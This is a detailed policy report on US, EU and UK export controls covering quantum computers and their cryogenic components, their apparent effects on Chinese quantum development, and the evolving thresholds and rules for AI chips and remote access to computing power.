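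The error rate is also harder to check than the number of qubits. It changes when engineers recalibrate a machine or improve its control software, so a machine can cross a control threshold after delivery without new hardware. To verify the error rate, an official needs access to the running machine or the maker's test data.

### Refrigerators, cold electronics and pure silicon

Most of the other quantum entries cover things that companies need for building quantum computers:

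| Item | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Refrigeration systems (3A904) | at least 600 microwatts of cooling power at or below 0.1 kelvin, for more than 48 hours |
| Two-stage pulse tube coolers (3A904) | able to stay below 4 kelvin, with at least 1.5 watts of cooling power at or below 4.2 kelvin |
| Cryogenic chips (3A901) | designed to work at or below 4.5 kelvin |
| Parametric amplifiers (3A901) | designed to work below 1 kelvin at 2–15 gigahertz, with a noise figure under 0.015 decibels |
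| Wafer probers (3B904) | able to test devices at or below 4.5 kelvin on wafers at least 100 millimetres wide |
| Enriched silicon and germanium (3C907 to 3C909) | less than 0.08 percent of unwanted isotopes |

Superconducting processors typically run at 0.02 kelvin or below. Every wire and component near the qubits adds heat, so a bigger processor needs a stronger refrigerator. The Bureau of Industry and Security based its threshold for refrigerators on the systems then on sale. It reasoned that laboratories tend to use the weakest ones for basic research and the strongest ones for developing larger quantum computers, but conceded that the distinction "is not clear-cut". Some physicists who don't work on quantum computing therefore need a licence for their refrigerators too.

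If BIS alone had controlled such refrigerators in 2019, European makers could have kept selling them. That gap is now much smaller because the EU list has the same 600-microwatt threshold and the United Kingdom has adopted broadly similar entries.

The cold chips are meant to solve a wiring problem. Ordinary control electronics don't work at such low temperatures and would heat nearby qubits, so engineers keep them at a distance and connect them by cables. With thousands of qubits, there would be too many cables and the signals would take too long. Chips that work at around 4 kelvin can sit inside the refrigerator. The amplifiers strengthen the faint signals from the qubits during readout. Wafer probers let developers test many qubit devices on a cold wafer much faster than before.

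Enriched silicon is used in quantum computers that store information in the spin of an electron, which makes the electron act like a tiny magnet. Almost 5 percent of natural silicon is silicon-29, whose nucleus is also slightly magnetic and disturbs the electron. Silicon-28 and silicon-30 don't have this problem. Officials can check the enrichment threshold fairly easily, because suppliers already ship enriched material with a certificate listing its isotopes.

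These inputs mainly serve superconducting and silicon-based computers. Other designs hold single ions or atoms in place and control them with lasers. The rule added no entries for lasers, although older entries already covered some. The entry for quantum computers applies to all these designs, but the controls on inputs affect some more than others.

### Licence-free trade between states with the same controls

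A worldwide licence requirement would have slowed trade between allies, who buy many of these parts from each other. BIS therefore created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC). If a country has adopted equivalent controls on an item, exporters can send that item there without applying for a licence.

A table on the BIS website shows which countries qualify for each item, and BIS adds countries as they adopt the controls. *Qualms About Quantum*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the countries in the first version of the table as close Western European allies plus Australia and Japan.

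The exception gives other governments a reason to adopt the same controls. BIS made License Exception STA, which normally lets companies send many controlled goods to close allies without a licence, unavailable for these goods. It left only a few narrow exceptions, such as those for temporary exports and replacement parts. An ally that hasn't adopted the controls can probably still get the goods, because officials start from a presumption of approval, but its suppliers have to apply for a licence and wait. Once the ally copies the entries into its own law, its suppliers no longer need to apply.

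To qualify, a country must control the same items at equivalent technical thresholds, but it doesn't have to refuse the same customers. Two governments could both list a 200-qubit computer, but one might approve a sale to China that the other would reject. The matching lists are therefore good evidence that governments agree on what to control, but much weaker evidence that they make the same decisions about individual exports.

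### Foreign researchers

BIS was much more lenient about sharing quantum technology with foreign nationals in the United States than about exporting quantum computers. Without an exemption, the deemed export rule would have required a company to get a licence before showing controlled quantum technology to a Chinese engineer in California, and the application would have faced a presumption of denial.

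BIS avoided this in several ways. Foreign employees and contractors who already worked at the affected organisations on 6 September 2024 could keep their access, including to later versions of the same technology. New staff from most countries don't need a licence either. For people from China, Russia and other countries in the most restricted groups, BIS issued a general licence, which employers can use without applying. It excludes anyone on the government's lists of restricted parties.

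In return, employers must send BIS an annual report with the same details about each of these people that a licence application would contain. When one of them leaves, the employer must report it within 30 days and say, if it knows, whether they are going to work in one of the restricted countries. BIS can then require a licence for a particular person if it sees a problem.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained this in unusual detail. It wrote that quantum computing research is a global effort in which laboratories constantly build on each other's results, and that there are too few experts to fill the available jobs. Temporary residents receive more than half of American degrees in quantum information science. BIS concluded that requiring licences for staff from the restricted countries "would be devastating to the continued progress" of the field. The American Physical Society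 and its partners had raised much the same concern in 2019.

The same rule treated other technologies more strictly. For a new type of transistor used in advanced chips, the general licence covers only people from restricted countries who already had their jobs. BIS issued no general licence for metal 3D printing, saying it lacked comparable information about that workforce.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a Chinese researcher can spend years learning how to build a listed machine and then take that knowledge home, and BIS gets only a report. But under a stricter rule, American laboratories might have lost many of their staff, some of whom would have taken their skills to competitors abroad. BIS gave a lot of weight to the control's effect on development in the United States, one of the three factors in Section 1758. It still left the question open, and asked the public what would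 happen if it withdrew the general licence.

### The European and British lists up to late 2026

Hogan Lovells names seven EU member states that adopted their own national control lists: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. These lists could differ in language, legal form and coverage, and a company in a member state without one might not have needed an export licence.

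The European Commission wanted a common list but faced a legal problem. It updates the EU list to reflect what member states have agreed to in the international regimes, and Wassenaar had not adopted the new entries. On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission used these commitments as the basis for adding the items to the EU list, and the new list took effect in all member states on 15 November 2025.

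The EU put the new items in a 500 series, which works much like the American 900 series. The last two digits often match. For example, quantum computers are 4A506 in the EU and 4A906 in the United States, and the refrigerators are 3A504 and 3A904. The two series use the same thresholds for refrigerators, cryogenic chips, amplifiers, wafer probers and enriched silicon. The EU series also includes some AI chips.

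The United Kingdom introduced its own 500 series on 16 December 2025, broadly in line with the EU, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The UK had controlled quantum computers since 2024, so the new series mainly changed the format of those controls.

By October 2026 European companies were asking for faster licences. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Export Controls*, describes a paper in which the industry group QuIC asks the EU to extend the general authorisation EU001 to South Korea. EU001 allows exports of most listed items to a few close partners without an individual licence. Ivezic points out that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licences take, so it is hard to tell how serious the delays are.

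## What have the quantum controls achieved?

The quantum controls have made some Western equipment harder for Chinese laboratories to get, but they have not visibly held back China's quantum computers. The country's best-known processors improved through each round of controls, and Chinese companies now make many of the parts that laboratories used to import. Nobody knows how good those processors would be without the controls.

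Most of these effects come from BIS's restrictions on exports to named Chinese quantum organisations, which began in 2021, and from several governments' decisions in 2023 and 2024 to add quantum computers and their parts to their control lists. The 2019 control on post-quantum cryptography is separate because BIS never meant it to deny anyone the technology.

### Post-quantum cryptography

The 2019 control probably did little to slow post-quantum cryptography. Cryptographers publish new algorithms so that others can try to break them, and published technology is mostly outside the export rules. Companies could also sell post-quantum products abroad under the same licence exception as ordinary encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology approved its first post-quantum standards on 13 August 2024, according to Vanderbilt Law School. One of them is based on Kyber, even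 though the 2019 entry names Kyber as an example of a controlled algorithm.

It is unclear whether the paperwork delayed individual products. The control let nearly everything through, so it can't show whether denying a technology limits its spread, which Section 1758 requires officials to consider.

### Cutting off Chinese quantum organisations

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk. According to Elias Huber's 2025 RUSI commentary, *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain*, exporters need a licence to send these organisations almost any American item, including ordinary laboratory equipment, and BIS usually denies it.

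In November 2021 BIS added three Chinese quantum organisations to the Entity List, including the Hefei National Laboratory and QuantumCTek, which makes quantum communication equipment (Ivezic, *China's Quantum Supply Chain*, PostQuantum). In May 2024 it added another 22, among them the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), whose physicists build the country's best-known quantum processors. Huber (2024) points out in *Technology Controls to Contain China's Quantum Ambitions Are Here* that BIS had tied its earlier additions to the Chinese military. This time it cited only the organisations' role in advancing China's quantum technology, and many of them do open research. In March 2025 BIS turned to the supply chain and added seven more organisations, including two refrigerator companies.

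The American control list entries of September 2024 changed little for Chinese organisations on the Entity List, which already needed a licence for nearly everything from the United States and could expect a refusal. The entries mattered more for other Chinese buyers. Adoption by allies also mattered, because the leading makers of dilution refrigerators are European, and the Entity List generally covers a European product only if it contains enough American technology.

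One reported case shows how much the controls depend on allies. The United Kingdom refused Oxford Instruments, a British maker of refrigerators, a licence to export equipment. The Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences then reportedly bought dilution refrigerators from Bluefors in Finland, whose own controls were not yet fully in force. The case comes from an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, summarised in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*. The British refusal changed the supplier and perhaps the delivery date, but it didn't stop the purchase.

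MERICS (2024), a German research institute that studies China, likewise concluded that countries' commercial interests and their disagreement over technical details were undermining the restrictions. The common EU list has since closed the gap between Britain and Finland.

There is also some evidence of delays. Huber wrote in 2024 that many researchers in Hefei had trouble getting parts from abroad, although people there often saw the problem as temporary. A year later he described disruptions to hardware development and to the training of researchers. He does not say in either article how long anyone waited or which projects stopped, so the articles are evidence that the controls caused trouble, but not of how much.

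### China's processors before and after

The Zuchongzhi processors from USTC offer the clearest comparison over time. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) reported 66 qubits and an average two-qubit error of about 5.9 × 10^-3. In December 2024, *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage with 105-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.0* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reported 105 qubits and an error of 3.8 × 10^-3. In three years the team had increased the number of qubits by 59 percent and cut the error by about a third.

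The Hefei National Laboratory and QuantumCTek both took part in this work and had been on the Entity List for most of that time. So the first round of controls did not stop them, though they could still buy from Europe. The 2024 processor is a poor test of the later rounds. It appeared seven months after USTC was added to the Entity List and three months after the American rule on quantum computers, so the team had probably bought most of its equipment before those controls began.

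Zuchongzhi 3.0 was almost as good as the best American superconducting processors. Google's Willow has the same number of qubits and a lower error. The Chinese processor's error was also almost four times the American entry's limit for a machine of its size, so an American machine good enough to need a licence would have been clearly better. This matters for the part of Section 1758 that concerns foreign development, because the entry for complete computers restricted something this team did not already have.

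Later results, from the 107-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.2, concern error correction. The most widely studied method is the surface code. Its size, called its distance, is roughly the number of physical errors it takes to corrupt the stored information. A distance-7 code uses 49 qubits to hold the information and 48 to check for errors. A team can show that its physical qubits are good enough for error correction if a larger code protects the stored information better than a smaller one.

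Google reached that point at distance 7 in August 2024, as *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) describes. 王 (2026) reports in a Chinese science newspaper article, *我国学者在量子纠错领域达到关键里程碑*, that the Hefei team reached it at the same distance in 2025, which puts China about a year behind. PostQuantum overlooks this result when it says that Zuchongzhi 3.2 had not publicly matched Google.

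On 4 December 2026 the team reported another step in *Science*. The team used error-corrected qubits to calculate as well as to store information, and was the first to demonstrate a full set of the basic operations called Clifford operations on surface codes in superconducting hardware. A general-purpose quantum computer needs at least one further type of operation. Quality was also still low, with the two-qubit operation scoring 0.643 and the two single-qubit operations about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team ran all these operations at distance 3, and its simulations suggest that physical errors must fall by about half before larger codes make the operations clearly more reliable.

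By then, USTC had been on the Entity List for two and a half years. The controls did not stop China's leading group, and the gap between it and Google does not seem to have grown. They may still have slowed it, because a laboratory can keep using refrigerators and instruments for years after it can no longer buy new ones.

### Home-made refrigerators and electronics

By PostQuantum's count, China had no manufacturer of dilution refrigerators in 2021 and at least ten by 2025. The refrigerators were supposed to be China's weak point because three European companies, Bluefors, Oxford Instruments and Leiden Cryogenics, held about 70 percent of the world market. The table compares some of the Chinese systems with two European ones. Western governments control refrigerators with at least 600 microwatts of cooling power.

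| Refrigerator | Cooling power at about 0.1 kelvin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| QuantumCTek ez-Q Fridge | 450 microwatts | deliveries since mid-2023 |
| Origin Quantum SL1000 | 1,000 microwatts | production line since June 2024 |
| CASQI, Beijing | 2,000 microwatts | published in December 2025 |
| Oxford Instruments Proteox | more than 850 microwatts | established product |
| Bluefors XLD1000sl | more than 1,000 microwatts | established product |

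The CASQI system reaches its high figure by running four cooling units in parallel, so the figure isn't directly comparable. But at least two Chinese organisations have built refrigerators above the control threshold.

Cooling power is only part of what a laboratory needs. Vibration can disturb qubits, and no Chinese manufacturer has published data on it. Many of the lowest temperatures these companies advertise were measured in empty refrigerators, without the hundreds of cables and working qubits that would warm them. The Chinese systems have been running for two or three years at most, while some Western ones have records going back a decade.

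It is also unclear how many refrigerators China makes. One company in Hefei says it can make 60 a year. In *The Quantum Industrial Base*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, CNAS researcher Constanza Vidal Bustamante doubted that China was producing them at volume. She thought manufacturers had supplied enough for top laboratories to continue their work but had not reached the level of Bluefors.

The dates support a weaker version of many commentators' claim that export controls created this industry. QuantumCTek was delivering refrigerators more than a year before the American rule of September 2024, so that rule can't have started the industry. The Entity List and the expectation of further controls are more plausible causes. CSSC Pengli, a company in Nanjing, started its quantum refrigerator project in 2018, the year BIS named quantum computing as a candidate for control. China's government was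 also pursuing self-reliance for its own reasons, and might have paid for such projects without the controls.

The controls helped Chinese suppliers find their first customers, a problem that money alone could not easily solve. Laboratories prefer proven equipment, but once they could no longer count on foreign equipment, they had a reason to try local products and help improve them. Huber describes a Chinese company that switched to making amplifiers and gave research groups discounted samples in return for feedback. Pengli's founder called the Entity List the "Honor Roll" and said that orders were flooding in, although he had an obvious interest in saying so.

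The pattern is similar for control electronics. In May 2025 Origin Quantum launched a control system for more than 500 qubits, which it describes as entirely Chinese. A year earlier it had introduced a type of microwave connector that China previously had to buy from Japan. The company says that about 80 percent of its Wukong computer is domestic, but PostQuantum notes that the rest probably includes parts the computer can't run without.

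The hardest parts to replace are now further down the supply chain:

- Pulse tube coolers do the first stage of cooling inside a modern dilution refrigerator. The main suppliers of suitable ones are Sumitomo in Japan and Cryomech, an American company that Bluefors owns.
- The best amplifiers for reading out many qubits at once come mainly from European companies. Chinese researchers have built similar devices, but apparently no Chinese company sells them.
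- Helium-3, a rare form of helium, is essential to dilution refrigerators. Most of it comes from the decay of tritium in nuclear weapons programmes, and China produces almost none.

The American and European lists already cover certain pulse tube coolers and amplifiers. If Chinese companies replace those as quickly as they replaced the refrigerators, the case for hardware controls will be much weaker.

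### Costs to Western companies and laboratories

BIS expected its September 2024 rule to bring about 800 more submissions. This figure includes the entries on chipmaking and 3D printing, so the quantum share is smaller. It doesn't measure how long exporters wait for an answer or how many customers give up.

The quantum market is small, which makes each lost customer more important. CNAS's *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026) found that demand was too low and fragmented to justify steady private investment in the specialised parts that quantum systems need. Many of the companies affected are start-ups without export lawyers. PostQuantum estimates that the world market for dilution refrigerators was worth roughly $200 million to $320 million in 2025. Liangyi, a Chinese manufacturer, earned 74 million yuan (about $10 million) in 2024, almost three times as much as the year before. European companies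 might otherwise have won some of that business, but the amount is unknown.

Industry groups have not filled this gap. Ivezic noted that QuIC asked for faster licences without providing data on delays. Its complaint may still be justified, since a laboratory that can't predict a delivery date has good reason to look for another supplier.

The harm to research is even harder to separate from the effects of other policies. In 2023 Sam Howell, a research assistant at CNAS, warned that controls could cut American scientists off from foreign ideas and early prototypes, and noted that China and the United States were each other's main partners in quantum research. BIS later avoided the most direct damage by setting lenient rules for foreign researchers in American laboratories.

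Huber thinks Chinese students and researchers have become less interested in moving to the United States, partly because of the Entity List and partly because of a Justice Department programme against Chinese espionage, which has since ended. The US government has also refused visas to some students. Western researchers have told Huber that China's quantum sector is now a "black box" to them. If so, the United States is losing some of its ability to judge China's progress, which officials need to know when they set control thresholds.

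Section 1758 requires officials to consider whether a control holds back development in the United States. American companies have continued to introduce better quantum computers since 2024, so the damage has not been dramatic. As with China, though, this progress doesn't show how much faster they would have moved without the controls.

### How long can the controls work?

Most analysts accept that the controls cause China short-term difficulties. They disagree about how long these will last and whether the delay is worth the controls' drawbacks.

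IISS analysts Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina think the controls can work where a few companies in allied countries make something hard to replace. According to The Quantum Insider, their examples are dilution refrigerators, other cryogenic systems, enriched silicon and control electronics. They expect controls on lasers and other parts with many suppliers to raise costs and slow purchases without preventing them. They also argue that governments must keep their own suppliers in business, because controls on a product are useless once its supplier fails or loses its customers to competitors.

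This is a sensible way to choose targets, but the examples already look dated. China makes its own refrigerators and control electronics, and the analysts acknowledge that Russia and China have some capacity to produce enriched silicon. Pulse tube coolers and helium-3 fit their description better.

*Strategic governance of quantum supply chains* (Cho, Kop and Lee, 2026), a journal article also led by Cho, describes these supply chains as narrow and fragile. That is a reason to think controls can hurt China, but equally a reason for care, because the same shortages can hurt Western laboratories.

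Other scholars doubt that there are many choke points. Alexandr Svetlicinii and Xueji Su of the University of Macau argue that the industry is harder to control because it is too young to have established supply chains, according to The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls*. Howell made a similar point in 2023, counting at least 12 competing types of quantum computer with little overlap in their critical parts. Blocking refrigerators could seriously set China back or make no difference, depending on which type succeeds.

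China is already working on several of them. *China unveils first-of-its-kind 'dual-core' quantum computer* (Bradley, June 2026) describes a Chinese machine that combines two arrays of neutral atoms in one processor. Neutral-atom computers need lasers instead of dilution refrigerators. China is a strong producer of lasers, and one Shanghai company has exported nearly a hundred sets to Harvard University.

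Huber expects broad controls to lose their effect within about a decade because the technology is at an early stage, suppliers and experts are spread internationally, and the American lead is limited. A researcher in China told him that "for most components, you can come up with a competitive substitute" with a few good PhDs and a few years. Developments in refrigerators fit this prediction, although they were already under way when he wrote.

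Even if he is right, ten years could be valuable, because governments and companies need years to replace today's encryption with post-quantum algorithms. A control that delayed a large quantum computer until they had finished would be useful. It would do much less for the broader goal of keeping a permanent lead, which Huber thinks American officials are now pursuing.

*Export Controls as Innovation Marketing* (Nguyen, 2025) makes a more basic criticism, that the controls are based on capabilities quantum technologies have not demonstrated. As the title suggests, declaring a technology too dangerous to export also advertises it. The Hefei results lend some support to Nguyen's argument, since a machine whose basic error-corrected operations fail so often is nowhere near breaking encryption. But the threat is more than marketing. Shor's algorithm would break much of today's encryption on a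 large enough machine, though it is uncertain when someone will build one.

### Why the evidence is thin

Companies sell so few quantum computers that controls have hardly any sales to prevent. The market for parts is larger, but a handful of purchases by a few laboratories can still noticeably change the sales figures. Analysts can try to estimate how many hundreds of thousands of AI chips reached a country, but the evidence on quantum computers comes mostly from research papers, company announcements and interviews.

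Some of these sources are unreliable. In November 2025, the commission that advises Congress on China warned that Chinese quantum breakthroughs often lack independent verification, according to PostQuantum. The main Zuchongzhi results come from detailed scientific papers, which are better evidence than a company's claim about its own refrigerator. Western exporters who want looser rules have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

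The controls are also recent. The EU list has applied in all member states only since November 2025. Before that, a Chinese buyer could look for a country with weaker rules. A laboratory that bought its refrigerators in 2022 may not need new ones until it builds a much larger machine, so a shortage might not affect published results until the late 2020s.

The effect of the controls is hard to measure, mainly because nobody can observe what China would have built without them. The Hefei team matched Google's error-correction result about a year later. With free access to Western equipment, perhaps it would have taken just as long, or perhaps it would have achieved the result before Google. Data on how long Chinese laboratories wait for parts, what they pay and which experiments they postpone would help distinguish these possibilities.

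## How are AI chips and computing power controlled?

The United States decides which AI chips to control mainly by how fast they do arithmetic. These controls began in October 2022, almost two years before it added quantum computers to its export control list. Since then it has extended its licence requirements to more chips and more countries, and in November 2026 to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. AI chips pose a problem that quantum computers don't, because companies sell them by the million and a buyer can often combine many weak chips to do the work of a few strong ones.

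### The old entry for neural network chips

The Commerce Control List had an entry for AI hardware well before 2022. Paragraph 3A001.a.9 covered "neural network integrated circuits" of any speed, so a slow specialised chip could fall under it while a fast general-purpose one did not. By the 2010s researchers were training most neural networks on graphics chips, which the entry did not cover because exporters did not classify them as neural network circuits.

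The Bureau of Industry and Security deleted the paragraph in September 2024, in the same rule that listed quantum computers. It explained that a newer entry, 3A090, already controlled chips that can be used for machine learning.

### The first threshold

BIS created 3A090 in October 2022, along with 4A090, which covers computers and circuit boards containing the listed chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

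- it could exchange data with other chips, apart from memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more;
- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to represent each number. A typical AI chip does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same score for both. The rule's example is a chip that scores 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

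The data rate mattered because chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

The licence requirement applied mainly to China, with a presumption of denial. BIS imposed the control unilaterally and promised to replace it if a multilateral regime adopted its own. BIS did not use Section 1758, because it considered the matter too urgent for that section's notice and comment period. BIS also left out deemed exports, so companies needed no licence under this control to share chip technology with Chinese engineers in the United States.

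Some companies complained that they had too little time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the controls a year later, that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

The condition on data rates was easy to avoid. Nvidia's A100, then one of the most widely used AI chips, exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second and had the same arithmetic speed. BIS found that some chips below its thresholds offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

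### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data rate from the entry in October 2023 and replaced the first score with total processing performance (TPP). Companies had told it that there were several ways to count operations per second, so the same chip could get different scores. The new definition is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

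A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count each of these as two operations. In practice, TPP is therefore the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the bit length of the input numbers. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero don't count.

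The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China after the 2023 rule, does 148 trillion, which gives a TPP of 2,368.

The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Only the parts of the chip made with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets both conditions in any row of this table:

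| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

BIS added density so that buyers could not get around the control by using more, smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the A100's design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6, so the second row would cover it. A designer can lower the density by spreading the same performance over a larger area, but larger chips cost more to make.

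The next table applies both versions of the entry to four Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds:

| Chip | TPP | Density | Data rate between chips (gigabytes per second) | Covered by the 2022 thresholds? | Covered by the 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
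| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, which is below the 2,400 threshold. Other controls start at a TPP of 1,600, but they cover only chips with a higher performance density than the H20's. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed.

But TPP measures only arithmetic, and the H20 reads from its memory faster than the original H100 does. This helps when a company runs a finished chatbot, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly as it generates text, and that often takes longer than the calculations. The H20 is therefore fairly good for running models, though poor for training them.

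In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling fast memory as a separate item through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule made it harder for Chinese companies to obtain memory for their own AI chips, but it did not add the H20 to the control list.

### How the chip thresholds compare with the quantum ones

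In both cases officials set fixed numerical thresholds for technology that keeps improving. The main threshold for AI chips has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 since 2022. Nvidia's B200, which came out two years later, has a TPP of about 36,000. If the threshold doesn't change, it will cover more and more ordinary products.

In 2023, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, already had a TPP slightly above the 4,800 threshold. BIS exempted chips with a lower TPP if the manufacturer neither designs nor markets them for data centres. For faster gaming chips, it created a licence exception. An exporter to China notifies BIS and can ship the chips after 25 days if officials don't object and the buyer isn't military. The quantum entry needs no similar provisions because quantum computers aren't bought for gaming.

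BIS drew the chip thresholds around products that companies were already selling in large numbers. The A100 is 4 percent above the first TPP threshold and 2 percent above the highest density threshold. The chip control therefore immediately reduced companies' sales and gave Nvidia a strong reason to design new products just below the thresholds. None of the best-known quantum computers meets the quantum thresholds. Quantum computer makers also sell only a few machines, so they have much less to gain from designing a special model for China.

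TPP is also easier to check than a quantum computer's error rate. It describes a chip's design, and all chips of the same model have nearly the same speed, so a laboratory can test a small sample. A quantum computer's error rate varies from machine to machine and changes when engineers recalibrate it.

The biggest difference between AI chips and quantum computers is how easily they can be combined. Two AI chips connected by ordinary network cables can share a training run, but turning two 50-qubit machines into a 100-qubit computer requires linking their qubits, which is still experimental. Officials can therefore judge fairly well what a quantum computer's owner can do with it by measuring that one machine, but they can learn little from an AI chip's total processing performance (TPP) unless they also know how many chips the owner has.

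### From single chips to data centres

The 2022 rule already covered computing power in bulk by requiring a licence for many items meant for a supercomputer in China. According to KPMG (2022), the rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can do 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64 bits, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). Multiplying speed in trillions of operations per second by bit length, as for TPP, gives 6.4 million for both thresholds.

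A Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia, even if the chips there could not be shipped to China without a licence. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

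In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, and to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated. For rented computing power, it only asked for comments, including on whether cloud companies should have to verify their customers' identities.

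The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then began to approve whole facilities. Under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a data centre in certain countries could apply for approval in advance and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The purpose was to speed up exports, but officials were now judging a data centre's security and customers as well as the chips it ordered.

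The most ambitious plan came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions based on country and quantity. It would also have controlled the weights of some AI models.

All its quantities were in TPP. Buyers in most countries would have shared a national limit of 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies would have had ways to exceed it. Small buyers had a yearly allowance outside that limit, and exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, according to JD Supra. That threshold is about 200 H100s.

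Companies in favoured places such as Japan, Taiwan, Britain and much of Western Europe could buy without such limits. For some transactions, they had to promise not to pass the chips on to other countries, even by renting out access, as Hogan Lovells explains. If an order was for more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive this promise before the first shipment.

BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows whether it could have kept count of chips country by country. In May 2025, after protests from industry and partner countries, the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says that exporters were then unsure which parts still applied, because some had restated older BIS guidance. The text stayed in the regulations until November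 2026.

### Changing terms for sales to China

The control list changed little in 2025 and 2026, but the terms for selling chips to China changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell the H20 there. The government used its power to notify a single company, so it did not have to amend 3A090. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory speed or data rate, which TPP does not measure.

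In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. In August President Trump said that the company would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the H200 decision into the January 2026 rule on case-by-case review. Only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second qualify for this review. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. The B200 exceeds both limits.

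The cap on exports to China and Macau is also measured in TPP, and is half of what the seller has shipped to American customers since the product came out. A seller that had shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers could apply to send up to 50,000 to China, or about 790 million TPP. That happens to match the AI Diffusion Rule's national limit for countries that were not under an arms embargo. But the cap in the January rule rises with American sales, so it sets no fixed limit on how much computing power China can buy.

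Applicants must also show that the exports won't delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that those customers need. They have to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and make sure that military users get no access.

The more lenient policy applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200 for its own data centre in another country, officials still start from a presumption of denial. This distinction makes more sense as a way to supervise sales than as a way to limit the company's computing power, which would be the same in either place. The sales can be supervised because an American laboratory has to test at least a sample from every shipment.

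### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its first general licence requirement aimed at rented computing power. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Under an executive order, American agencies now call AI "super intelligence".

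The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will give companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. This includes companies whose parent is based in one of these countries. Officials decide licence applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster points out several details that make the rule hard to avoid. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies to computing power in one data centre or spread across linked ones that share work and data as a single system. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold years after buying its chips, it needs a licence then, even if it was not a party to the original export. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers.

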